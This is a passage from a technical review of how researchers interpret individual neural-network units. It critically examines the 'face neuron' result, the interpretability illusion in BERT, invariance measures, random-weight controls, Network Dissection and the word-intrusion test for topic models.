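(The paper also gives the last two figures as 76.8% and 74.6%.) Conventional deep autoencoders and K-means, also trained for three days on 1,000 machines, reached 70.9% to 72.5% on faces.

At 81.7% accuracy, the unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 images. Always answering "no face" would misclassify all 13,026 faces, nearly twice as many errors. The best linear filter made about 9,600 errors. Each of these filters was a random patch from the training images, which Le and colleagues compared with every test image by the cosine of the angle between them. If up to 3% of the 100,000 patches contained faces, the best filter may well have been a picture of a face. The trained unit beat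 it by 7.7 percentage points, or about 2,800 images, which is a clear improvement over matching a template but still far from reliable detection.

The accuracy also does not show which kinds of error the unit made. If all 6,800 errors were missed faces, the unit recognised only 48% of the faces but never responded to other images. If all were false alarms, it recognised every face but also responded to 28% of the other images. It probably made both kinds of error, since the paper's histograms show that faces tended to produce outputs above zero and other images outputs below zero.

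The difference would matter where faces are rarer than in the test, in which they made up more than a third of the images. Among 1,000 patches of which 30 are faces, a unit that flagged all the faces and 28% of the rest would flag about 300 patches, and nine out of ten of those would not be faces. Calling the unit a "face detector" is therefore generous. The evidence better supports saying that it responds more strongly to most faces than to most other images.

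### Labels in the judging

Le and colleagues trained the network without labels, but they used labels to choose the unit the paper is about. Without the 13,026 labelled faces, they would have had to look through a huge number of units for one that seemed to respond selectively to faces. They also chose the unit and its threshold using the same images they used to report its accuracy. A stricter procedure would choose both using half of the images and report the accuracy on the other half.

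With 37,000 images, this shortcut probably made little difference. The standard error of an accuracy near 81.7% is √(0.817 × 0.183/37,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so lucky test images can't explain a lead of 17 points over guessing. But the best of many units may also score well without having learned anything. Some units with random weights will happen to respond to a pale oval in the middle of the picture. They would separate faces from other objects to some extent on any set of similar photographs, so a second test set would not remove this effect.

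The untrained network is the right control for this effect because it differs from the trained network only in the absence of learning. It has the same structure and number of units, and its best unit is scored on the same images with the same choice of thresholds. That unit scores 67.0%, which is 2.2 points above guessing, and the trained network's best unit scores 14.7 points higher still. Comparing the trained network's best unit with an average untrained unit would have been unfair, because the maximum over many units is higher than the average even without learning.

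The table's other comparisons, with first-layer units and linear filters, show that a single layer is not enough for the result. To find out whether the unit had to learn from faces, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which the face detector found one and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%. This is strong evidence that faces in the training data mattered, although the smaller training set may have contributed to the drop, and the paper has no run with an equal number of other images removed. The retrained network's best unit still scored 5.5 points above the untrained network's, so more than a third of the gain from training did not require images with detectable faces.

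All these scores could be inflated because the faces came from one collection and the other pictures from another. A unit could score higher by responding to any difference between the collections, such as how photographers framed their subjects. The test for human bodies is less open to this problem because its positive and negative examples came from the same benchmark. In that test, the best unit beat the best linear filter by 8.6 points, a slightly larger margin than for faces.

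*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) repeated the experiment on far fewer machines, using a similar network with 1.8 billion weights trained on 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Its best unit for faces reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for the best unit of an untrained network and 64.7% for guessing. The best units for bodies and cats reached 80.2% and 73.0%. This makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one training run. A network with 11 billion weights did worse on all three (86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%), so increasing size alone did not make the units more selective.

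An untrained network can also have units that look meaningful. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and searched its last convolutional layer for units that responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. They found an average of 250 among the layer's 43,264 units, whereas chance alone would give about 43 at their significance level of 0.001. These units also responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and images computed for them had a face-like arrangement. This does not contradict the low scores of untrained networks in the other two studies, because a statistically significant preference is much easier to achieve than good image classification. But a unit's preference for faces, or even a face-like image computed for it, does not prove that the unit's response was learned.

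Le and colleagues also reported 15.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. To get this result, they added classifiers to the network and trained the whole network further on labelled images. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, so unsupervised learning accounted for 2.2 points of the 6.5-point improvement. This result reflects how useful all the features are together and is not evidence for the face neuron.

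### The 48 images, the computed face and the curves

After choosing the unit, Le and colleagues used two kinds of picture to check whether its preferred input was a face. They first printed the 48 test images that activated it most. Readers could look for features these images shared, such as a dark background behind the faces, which an accuracy figure can't show. However, 48 is only 0.4% of the number of faces in the test set, and the butterfly unit in AlexNet shows how little such a small group may reveal about the rest. The images also came from the labelled set used to choose the unit, so they are not independent confirmation. Ranking random YouTube frames, in which faces were much rarer, would have been a harder test.

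Activation maximization produced the second picture, with the image vector's length fixed and no learned prior. It looked like a face. Unlike the 48 photographs, it could not include collars or studio backgrounds merely because they accompany faces, though it has the usual limits of a computed image. Le and colleagues regarded the two methods as complementary, since the top images may reflect noise and the search may stop at a local maximum.

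They then tested how steady the unit's response was by shifting and rescaling 10 face images and plotting its average response against the size of the change. For rotation in depth, they used 10 sequences of turning heads from another collection, the Sheffield Face Database. The response was robust to these changes, which is evidence that the unit does more than match one template. Using a second collection also makes it a little less likely that the unit had merely picked up a peculiarity of the first.

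But the curves average over only ten faces, and averaging can hide large changes. If a shift raises the response from 1 to 2 for five faces and lowers it from 2 to 1 for the other five, the average stays at 1.5 and the curve is flat. The curves also cover only faces, so they can't show whether the response to a shifted face still exceeds the response to a different shifted object, such as a clock.

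### Object-selective features from a simpler method

The face neuron might have depended on the size or design of Le and colleagues' network, or on how people frame videos. Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012) used a much simpler method and less convenient data in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They cut 57 million greyscale patches of 32 × 32 pixels from YouTube thumbnails at random positions and scales. Most patches showed clutter or parts of objects, and they estimated that far fewer than 0.1% contained a well-framed face.

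They first used a variant of K-means to learn 6,400 filters for 8 × 8 pixel image patches. They then grouped similar filters by starting with one at random and repeatedly adding any filter close enough to a member of the group. They kept 128 groups. Each group's output was the largest response among its filters, so it tolerated small changes in the pattern. A second round of K-means on these outputs produced 150,000 higher-level features. Training took three days on 30 machines.

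Like Le and colleagues, they used labelled images afterwards to search for features that responded to faces. They measured each feature by the area under its precision-recall curve, where an uninformative feature scores about the share of faces in the test set. A handful of features did well, and the best scored 86%. A linear support vector machine trained on the pixels of labelled images scored 77%.

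The best unsupervised feature beat a supervised classifier, but it had an advantage because it was chosen from 150,000 using labelled images, while the classifier was a single candidate. No untrained network was tested to show how much this selection raised the score. The nearest substitute is a set of features that K-means learned directly from the 32 × 32 patches. These were only edges and arcs, and the best of them scored about 45%. Training on a smaller set with more faces raised the best score to 64%, because some features then resembled individual faces.

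The top images in this study are better evidence than the 48 faces because they came from the unlabelled patches. Coates and colleagues grouped several higher-level features into one that was meant to tolerate larger changes in position and scale. Nearly all the strongly activating patches they showed were faces, although faces were very rare in the collection. A unit with only a slight preference for faces would be unlikely to produce this result. The combined feature scored 80% on the labelled images, lower than the best single feature. Coates and colleagues thought this score might understate the feature's quality, since the patches seemed more varied than the labelled faces. They may be right, but this is also another case of researchers trusting attractive pictures over a measurement.

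The experiment supports the general claim that unlabelled images are enough for a network to develop features selective for faces. Because the patches were random crops, it also rules out the explanation that these features arose because video makers centred faces in the frame. However, both studies concern an unusually common and distinctive object, and in both, researchers started with a category and searched for a unit that matched it, rather than picking a random unit and trying to interpret it.

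### One unit with several meanings

Starting from the unit is riskier, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each sentence into 768 numbers in its last layer, and they treated each number as a unit. They ranked the sentences in several collections by the output of unit 221. The top sentences in a collection of questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list suggests a clear meaning on its own, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

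To find out how typical this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 units at random and had two people judge the top ten sentences for each. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets (80%), compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Randomly chosen directions produced patterns as often as units did. Across four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. So most of the patterns were really in the sentences, but a unit's pattern often changed from one collection to another.

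Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region of the 768-dimensional space. The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction within one region tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction stands for. In another region, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours. Unusual sentences also recur across the top tens. One Quora question about a rap lyric was among the top sentences for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of the top-ten places. The effect persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, so the outliers were not its only cause. The judges also contributed, as one found 27 patterns in 33 sets and another only 23 in 40.

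These results come from one language model, and the same study found some directions linked to the same words in all four collections. But a similar problem exists in image networks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with the ADE20k image collection and once with Pascal. The automatic method they used compares where a unit is highly active with where people have marked objects in the images. The two labels were very different for 60 units. One unit was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

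A unit's two labels more likely differ because the image collections differ in content than because the unit responds to both pool tables and horses, for example, which would make each label half right. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. When Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the units for the label from the other collection, the score was usually too low to count as detection. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that a description of a modern sparse autoencoder's latent based on its top examples may not match the latent's role, even if the latent reappears reliably. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which Le and colleagues did only for the turning heads.

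## Measuring invariance

A face detector should keep responding when a face moves or turns, so Le and colleagues plotted their unit's response to shifted, rescaled and turning faces. But a detector must also be selective. A unit whose output is always 1 has perfectly flat curves and detects nothing. A unit that responds only to one exact photograph is as selective as possible, but it stops responding when the object moves by a few pixels. A useful measure should therefore give a high score only to a unit that responds steadily to its own pattern and weakly to most other inputs.

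### Units trained to change slowly

The objects in front of an eye usually change slowly, while the light reaching any one point of the retina changes with every small movement. A feature that changes slowly is therefore likely to reflect the objects. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, used this idea to train units without labels. Slow feature analysis looks for a function of the input whose output y varies as little as possible over time:

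minimise the average of (dy/dt)², with average y = 0 and average y² = 1

The condition on y² rules out a constant output. Each further unit must also be uncorrelated with all the slower ones.

For training, they made artificial films by shifting, turning and zooming a small window over 36 photographs from van Hateren's collection. Each input was a pair of consecutive 16 × 16 pixel frames, reduced to 100 principal components, and each unit was a quadratic function of this input:

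g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

The matrix H weights products of two input values, the vector f weights the values themselves, and c is a constant. The unit 1.1x₁² + x₂², used earlier to show how activation maximization can mislead, is an example with f and c equal to zero.

Berkes and Wiskott compared their units with the complex cells of V1. Like a simple cell, a complex cell responds to bars of one orientation, but it tolerates small changes in their position. To tell the two types apart, physiologists move a grating across the receptive field and divide the size of the oscillation in the response by the average response. They call a cell complex if the ratio is below 1. Among the 100 slowest units, the highest ratio was 0.16, and 98 units combined tolerance to position with a Gabor-like optimal stimulus. The other two, which were the slowest of all, responded to the average brightness of the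 patch and to the square of that average, rather than to any pattern.

The units matched recorded complex cells well but not completely. Their orientation bandwidths did not differ significantly from the cells' (p > 0.8), but their frequency bandwidths clustered between 0.3 and 1.4 octaves, while the cells' were spread much more evenly. Ten units also responded at least 20% less when a grating grew beyond a certain length, as some complex cells do.

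In control experiments, films that included shifts produced units that had Gabor-like optimal stimuli and tolerated shifts. Films with only rotation produced circular patterns, and films with only zoom produced small spots in the centre of the patch, neither of which occurs in V1. The units learned to tolerate the changes the researchers put into the films, so their resemblance to complex cells depends partly on that choice.

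Berkes and Wiskott also replaced the photographs with cloudy noise that had the same pairwise correlations between pixels but no real edges, and got almost identical results. By contrast, the edge filters learned by sparse coding and ICA depend on structure that such noise lacks. A unit can therefore look and behave like an edge detector even if its training images contained no real edges.

### The changes a quadratic unit tolerates

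The gratings tested only a few kinds of change. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, showed how to find the changes that least affect a quadratic unit's output, without having to choose those changes in advance. Their method starts from the optimal stimulus x⁺, the input of fixed norm r that gives the highest output. For a quadratic unit, a search over a single number finds this global maximum.

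At the maximum, every change lowers the output, except when several directions tie. They therefore looked for the directions in which it falls most slowly. If w is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to x⁺, the second derivative of the output along the sphere of inputs with norm r is

wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺)/r²

The closer this is to zero, the better the unit tolerates the change. To see what a direction means, they followed the path

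x(α) = cos α · x⁺ + sin α · r w

until the output fell below 80% of its maximum or α reached 90°.

For example, let the unit be 1.1x₁² + x₂² + 0.2x₃², with r = 1. The optimal stimulus is (1, 0, 0). Towards x₂ the second derivative is −0.2, and the output is still 91% of the maximum at 90°. Towards x₃ it is −1.8, and the output falls to 80% at about 30°. One of the trained units behaved similarly. Its output was 99.6% of the maximum at the end of a path that shifted the stripes, but it fell below 80% at α = 55° on a path that turned them. (The angle α measures distance along the path, not how far the stripes turn.)

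The inputs in this study had 50 dimensions, so each unit had 49 directions to test. Some of these would look well tolerated by chance, so Berkes and Wiskott built random quadratic functions whose outputs had the same mean and variance on the training images, and computed 50,000 second derivatives from them. They counted a trained unit's tolerance as significant if it exceeded the 95% limit set by the random functions. Of the directions in the first 50 trained units, 28% were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and 46 units had at least three significant directions.

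The baseline shows that training produced tolerance, but the researchers chose the names for the directions. They displayed six selected directions, which they described as changes of phase, position, size, frequency, orientation and curvature. They warned against judging a direction by its picture alone. One direction looked like unstructured texture, but adding it to the optimal stimulus bent the stripes into a curve. Other researchers had discarded some directions as "unstructured" because of such pictures.

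### A score for any unit

Most networks are not quadratic functions, so they need a measure that relies only on a unit's outputs. In 2009 Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, gave every unit i a threshold tᵢ and said that the unit "fires" when its output hᵢ passes it:

fᵢ(x) = 1 if sᵢhᵢ(x) > tᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The sign sᵢ is +1 or −1, because some units may signal their feature with low values instead of high ones. The score compares two firing rates:

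G(i) = average of fᵢ(x) over random inputs x

L(i) = average of fᵢ over transformed versions of the unit's preferred inputs

S(i) = L(i) / G(i)

The preferred inputs are those that drive the unit close to its maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues set each threshold so that the unit fires on 1% of random inputs, which prevents a unit from scoring well by being active all the time. Since L cannot exceed 1, the highest possible score is 1/0.01 = 100. Some units repeat the same output so often that no threshold gives 1%. These units fire slightly more often, so their highest possible score is lower.

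The main test used videos of natural scenes. The transformed versions of each preferred patch were the patch itself and the patches at the same place in the five frames before it and the five frames after. A unit that fires on 8 of these 11 frames has L = 8/11 = 0.727 and a score of about 73, while one that fires only on the preferred frame scores about 9. The camera recorded 60 frames per second, so the 11 frames cover a sixth of a second and contain only small movements. Separate videos showed translation, rotation in the plane of the picture, and rotation in depth, as when an object turns to show its side.

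A second test used artificial gratings, which allow exact control but lack some of the complex changes found in videos. After finding the grating that excited a unit strongly, the researchers shifted its stripes or turned them in small steps and counted how often the unit still fired. Across 378 single-layer autoencoders, the scores for shifted gratings and for videos of translation were positively correlated, which is good evidence that the score does not depend on one type of stimulus. The correlation was weaker for rotation, perhaps because the researchers turned the camera by hand, which added other movements.

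### What the networks scored

The 378 autoencoders differed in how strongly training enforced sparse activity and penalised large weights. The best one scored 32.41 on the videos, compared with 25.88 for a network trained without either constraint. If every unit fired on exactly 1% of random inputs, these scores would correspond to firing on about 3.6 and 2.8 of the 11 frames, respectively.

The highest-scoring networks had Gabor-like filters, so the score partly agreed with visual inspection. But unconstrained networks, whose weights formed fine high-frequency patterns, also scored well, at 25.88, or 80% of the best result. The paper gives no score for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of either score required learning. Even random filters would probably fire on several frames in a row, since neighbouring frames are similar.

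To study depth, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 73 autoencoders with one to three layers and various penalties on large weights. They then retrained the best network of each depth 100 times from different random starting weights. Deeper networks scored higher, and the difference was too consistent to be explained by the starting weights (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), but it was small compared with the effect of good settings for sparsity and weight size. Deeper networks tolerated rotation better and translation slightly worse.

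The tiny p-value also has a narrow meaning, because the researchers chose the settings by the same invariance score. They had seven penalties to choose from for each layer, so deeper networks had many more possible combinations than the seven settings of a single-layer network. Retraining removes the effect of lucky starting weights, but not this advantage for deeper networks.

The gains were much larger in a convolutional deep belief network with two layers:

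| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Turned gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Goodfellow and colleagues emphasised that the largest relative increase, about 80%, was for rotation in depth, the most complex change they tested. The ceiling of 100 makes this comparison less impressive than it sounds. The score for shifted gratings could have risen by at most 46%, and it rose 85% of the way to the ceiling. The score for rotation in depth rose only 10% of the way, to 19.3, which means that the units fired on about two of the 11 frames, including the preferred frame.

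### Choices that affect the score

Much of the convolutional network's invariance came from its design. Pooling makes a unit tolerate small shifts, whatever pattern it has learned. Receptive fields are also larger in the second layer (31 × 31 pixels) than in the first (11 × 11), and a given shift is smaller relative to a larger field. The researchers acknowledged that the invariance was built in and treated the high scores as a check that their measure worked. The scores do support the measure, but they are weak evidence that the network learned invariance from images.

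Some of the network scores also covered only part of the network. In the depth experiment, the score was the average over the top 20% of units in the last layer. This was sensible because a good network might use some units for an object's identity and others for its position, and the position units should not tolerate shifts. But such a score does not show how invariant a typical unit is. If two of ten units score 60 and 40 and the other eight score 5 each, the average of the top 20% is 50, while the average of all ten is 14.

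In the same experiment, the researchers chose each unit's sign to maximise its score. For example, a unit that scored 10 when high values counted as firing and 18 when low values did would be recorded as 18. The comparison of the 378 single-layer networks instead averaged all units and fixed every sign at +1, so its scores are not comparable with those from the depth experiment.

In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues objected that nothing justifies a threshold of exactly 1%, and that the original paper offers no method for choosing the proportion of units. They also tested the score on image classifiers trained with increasing amounts of rotation, scaling or shifting. This training should make a network more invariant, but in many cases the score fell.

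That result is weak evidence against the original score, because they changed how it is computed. They estimated the thresholds from a bell curve to save memory, and they averaged L over a whole dataset, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues averaged it over preferred inputs. A unit might fire on 1% of the original images and 1% of the rotated ones even if these are entirely different images. L then equals G, and the score is 1 however unsteady the unit is.

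Their own measure needs no threshold. It divides the variance of a unit's response across versions of the same image by the variance across different images, so a low value means high invariance. Suppose a unit responds with 9 and 7 to two versions of one photograph, and with 1 and 3 to the same two versions of another. The variance within each photograph is 2, the variance between photographs averages 20 over the two versions, and the ratio is 0.1. By this measure, the classifiers trained on more heavily transformed images did show more invariance.

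### Sensitivity to every small change

With gratings and videos, the researcher decides which changes to test. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, instead measured how much a network's whole code changes when any pixel changes slightly. They squared the derivative of every unit's output hⱼ with respect to every pixel xᵢ and added up the results:

‖J(x)‖² = Σⱼ Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)²

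For sigmoid units with weights Wⱼᵢ, this becomes

‖J(x)‖² = Σⱼ [hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)]² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ²

They added this quantity to the reconstruction error as a penalty during training. The penalty alone would favour a code that never changes, but such a code can't reconstruct different images. The network therefore has to stay sensitive to differences between training examples while becoming less sensitive to other changes. Reconstruction provides the selectivity that the 1% threshold provides in the firing-rate score.

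A network can lower the penalty without learning anything about shifts or rotations if its units' outputs move close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid is flat there, so the units count as insensitive. With the same weights, the factor [h(1 − h)]² is 0.0625 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.00038, or 163 times smaller, at 0.02. In the contractive autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, 86% of units were below 0.05 or above 0.95 for an average image. A sparse autoencoder tends to have low sensitivity for the same reason, since its outputs are mostly near zero.

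Rifai and colleagues reported that networks with low sensitivity tended to have low classification error after further training on labels. Among six models of the digits, the contractive autoencoder had the lowest sensitivity and the lowest error (1.14%), while an ordinary autoencoder had the highest sensitivity and the highest error (1.78%). Sensitivity was a poorer guide to how much the errors differed. On greyscale photographs, two denoising autoencoders had almost the same sensitivity, 4.85 and 4.94 (in units of 10⁻⁵), but their errors were 49.0% and 54.8%.

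Derivatives describe only the effects of tiny changes, and moving a face by several pixels is a larger change. A technical report on the same model, *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011), therefore compared distances between images with distances between their codes. In most of the other models, the code became relatively less sensitive as the distance from a training image grew, whereas in the contractive autoencoder, relative sensitivity first rose, up to about the largest distance between two training images. The contractive autoencoder therefore responded weakly to small disturbances of an image and more strongly to the larger differences between images. *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011) added a penalty on how fast the derivatives themselves change, to extend the tolerance of small disturbances further from each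 training image.

### Steady units that have no name

The sum of squared derivatives can't show whether individual units are interpretable, because rotating the code replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but doesn't change the sum.

Berkes and Wiskott tried such a rotation on their 100 slow units in 2005. All the mixed units still had Gabor-like optimal stimuli and tolerated shifts, with a highest ratio of 0.37, so each would have passed as a complex cell on those two tests. Only a map of their responses to the full range of gratings revealed that some responded to several orientations and stripe widths, which recorded complex cells do not do. The mixing preserved most of the units' invariance but made them harder to describe.

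A unit with several meanings could also get a perfect firing-rate score. Suppose half of its preferred inputs are horizontal edges and the other half are patches of foliage, and it fires on all 11 frames around each one. If it also fires on 1% of random inputs, it scores 100. The formula measures whether the unit responds steadily around each preferred input, but doesn't compare the preferred inputs with one another.

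Finding one change that leaves a unit's output unchanged does not settle what the unit represents. Berkes and Wiskott pointed out in 2006 that for almost any image except the optimal one, a unit's output stays constant over a large family of changes. With 50 input dimensions and a fixed norm, this family has 48 dimensions. The family may include rotation, but it also includes countless changes that nobody could describe.

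Goodfellow and colleagues tried to measure meaning separately from invariance by calculating how much information each unit's response carried about the object categories in Caltech-101. None of their networks gave good results. They suspected that learning algorithms were not yet good enough to produce features selective for such categories from natural images alone. A simpler explanation is that the training photographs showed outdoor scenes chosen to contain no artificial objects, while many Caltech-101 categories are artificial objects.

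## Controls with random features and tests with human judges

A picture or an invariance curve is evidence of learning only if an untrained unit would produce a different one. Le and colleagues checked this for the face neuron by scoring an untrained copy of their network, but most papers of the period had no such control. Most also relied on the researchers' own opinion of what a unit responded to, although by 2009 work on text was already using a test in which outside judges gave answers that could be marked right or wrong.

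### Stripes from random filters

In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues gave a one-layer convolutional network random filters and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The classifier reached an average accuracy of 53% on Caltech-101. Training the filters, first without labels and then with them, raised accuracy only to 54.2%. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues set out to explain why random filters did so well.

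They analysed a unit that applies one k × k filter f at every position in an n × n patch x, squares the outputs and adds them up:

p(x) = Σᵢⱼ [(f ∗ x)ᵢⱼ]²

Here f ∗ x is the grid of filter outputs. Suppose the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, and that its strongest component is not uniform brightness. Then, among all patches of length 1, a set of stripes that fills the whole patch gives the highest activation:

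x[m,s] = (√2/n) cos(2πvm/n + 2πhs/n + φ)

The numbers v and h pick out the wave that is strongest in the filter. The phase φ can take any value.

The proof treats the patch as a sum of waves. Applying the filter multiplies each wave's amplitude by the filter's amplitude for that wave, and the sum of squares adds the resulting energies. If a random filter has an amplitude of 3 for one wave and 2 for another, a patch made only of the first wave gives an activation of 9, a patch made only of the second gives 4, and an equal mixture gives 6.5. The activation is therefore highest when the patch contains only the wave for which the filter has the largest amplitude, even if the difference is small. Moving the stripes changes only the phase φ, which doesn't affect the energies, so the activation stays the same.

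Activation maximization on such a unit would thus produce clean stripes, and the unit's response would stay constant as the stripes shifted, even if its filter were pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had acknowledged that pooling built invariance into their convolutional network. The theorem states this precisely, though for a different kind of pooling.

In most networks the filter does not wrap around, and for these Saxe and colleagues proved that some set of stripes comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the highest possible activation. The bound is useful only when the patch is much larger than the filter. It guarantees nothing for the 6 × 6 filters and 20 × 20 patches in their illustration, because it allows a gap of 43.2‖f‖², while no patch of norm 1 can raise the activation above 36‖f‖².

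They also tested whether this property helps a classifier. They built networks in 11 designs, with different filter and pool sizes, and compared each with a version that had a different random filter at every position, which the theorem does not cover. The tests used grey versions of two photograph collections. Using one filter throughout raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on NORB, which shows toys, and by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories. The networks without a repeated filter still did significantly better than a classifier trained on raw pixels, so the theorem explains only part of the success of random weights.

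Training improved every design. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and the best random one 53.2%. However, many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better design. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unsupervised learning, because the trained networks were further trained on labels, a step Saxe and colleagues cut short to save time.

On the full NORB collection, a network with random weights reached 95.2% accuracy, higher than the published results for a trained convolutional network (94.4%) and two kinds of deep Boltzmann model (93.5% and 92.8%). A trained network of nearly the same design, with 16 sets of filters instead of 48, reached 96.1%. Saxe and colleagues recommended that researchers report the accuracy of random weights alongside their own results, because a high accuracy may reflect the design of the network more than the features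 it learned.

### Random mixtures of units

An untrained network shows what a unit can do without learning. A separate question is whether the individual units of a trained network have any special status. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random mixtures of units from the same layer. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the image x, the top image for unit i is the one that maximises

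⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, so that the product is just the activation of unit i. For a random mixture, they replaced eᵢ with a list v of random numbers and again looked for the images with the highest values. The images came from a set that the network had not seen in training.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" printed rows of the images that most strongly activated single units and random mixtures of units, both for a network trained on MNIST digits and for AlexNet. For the digits, it described one unit as sensitive to a "lower round stroke" and one random mixture as sensitive to a "lower left loop". It found the rows for units and mixtures equally meaningful, and concluded that the information about meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

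Szegedy and colleagues also made this judgment by eye. They wrote the captions themselves, printed four rows of digits for single units and four for random mixtures, and reported no score and no outside raters. One caption describes a unit as responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and a random mixture has a similar two-part caption. Almost any row of similar digits would fit some caption of that form.

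The top images for a direction can also look uniform when the direction mixes more than one pattern, because the pattern with the higher activations can fill the whole top row, as with the unit that responds to both cats and cars. For example, if units a and b have the same highest activation, images that excite a can take all the top places for the mixture 0.8a + 0.6b, leaving out those that excite b.

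### Counting labelled detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, repeated the comparison with a score that covers a whole collection of images. They combined several collections in which people had marked textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and a program added a colour name for every pixel. This gave them 1,197 concepts. For each unit k, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions, and marked the regions above the threshold in every image. They then compared these regions M with the regions L that carried the label of a concept c:

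IoU = (total area in both M and L) / (total area in M or L)

A unit counted as a detector of the concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. If it passed for several concepts, it counted only as a detector of the one with the highest ratio. The score for a layer was the number of different concepts that its units detected.

The limit of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit is highly active over 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and they share 200, the ratio is 200/3,800, or about 0.053. The unit counts as a detector, although four fifths of its active area lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other limits changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked, so the score is more useful for comparing networks than for proving that a particular unit detects a particular concept.

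The main comparison in "Network Dissection" used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Multiplying the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix turned each unit into a mixture of all 256. The rotated layer had 80% fewer concept detectors than the original, whereas it should have had about as many if meaningful directions were common in the space of activations. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors.

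The next layer can undo the rotation, as it can any invertible mixture of units. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also showed that a network can learn from the rotated layer. When they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectors fell in both.

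The two designs support different conclusions that can both be right. Szegedy and colleagues showed that similar top images are not evidence that a unit is special, because a random mixture can produce them too. Bau and colleagues showed that, in the networks they rotated, units match labelled concepts across many images much better than random mixtures do. The extended study includes a case that fits both findings, a mixture that seemed to detect heads. Its top images were very consistent, but it overlapped less with the marked heads across the whole collection than the best single unit did.

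Bau and colleagues' score depends on the list of concepts, so a unit scores badly if it responds to something people can recognise but nobody has labelled. They also took units for which people had agreed on a description and asked raters whether the automatic labels described the regions where those units were most active. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions people had written. The gap in the first layer arose partly because the collection had too few suitable labels for simple colours and textures, so the method is least reliable for the kind of feature most early papers showed.

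The rotation experiments used networks trained with labels. Networks trained without labels, for instance to colour grey photographs or to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. *Network Dissection* also found that batch normalization, which rescales activations, reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization whitens the activations, letting the network rotate its axes more easily during training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which used the same method, reports many interpretable units in both supervised and unsupervised models.

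### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A labelled collection replaces the researcher's judgment with a fixed set of labels. Another approach keeps human judgment but asks people questions that have right and wrong answers. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced such a test for topic models, which learn from unlabelled documents. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. Researchers usually printed the most probable words of a few topics and left readers to judge whether the words belonged together.

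In the word-intrusion test, people see the five most probable words of a topic in random order, together with an intruder. The intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high one in another, so that it doesn't stand out merely because it is rare. Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow*, where nearly everyone picks *apple*. If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess. The score of a topic is

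precision = (number of people who pick the intruder) / (number of people asked)

With six words, guessing gives an average of 1/6, or about 0.17.

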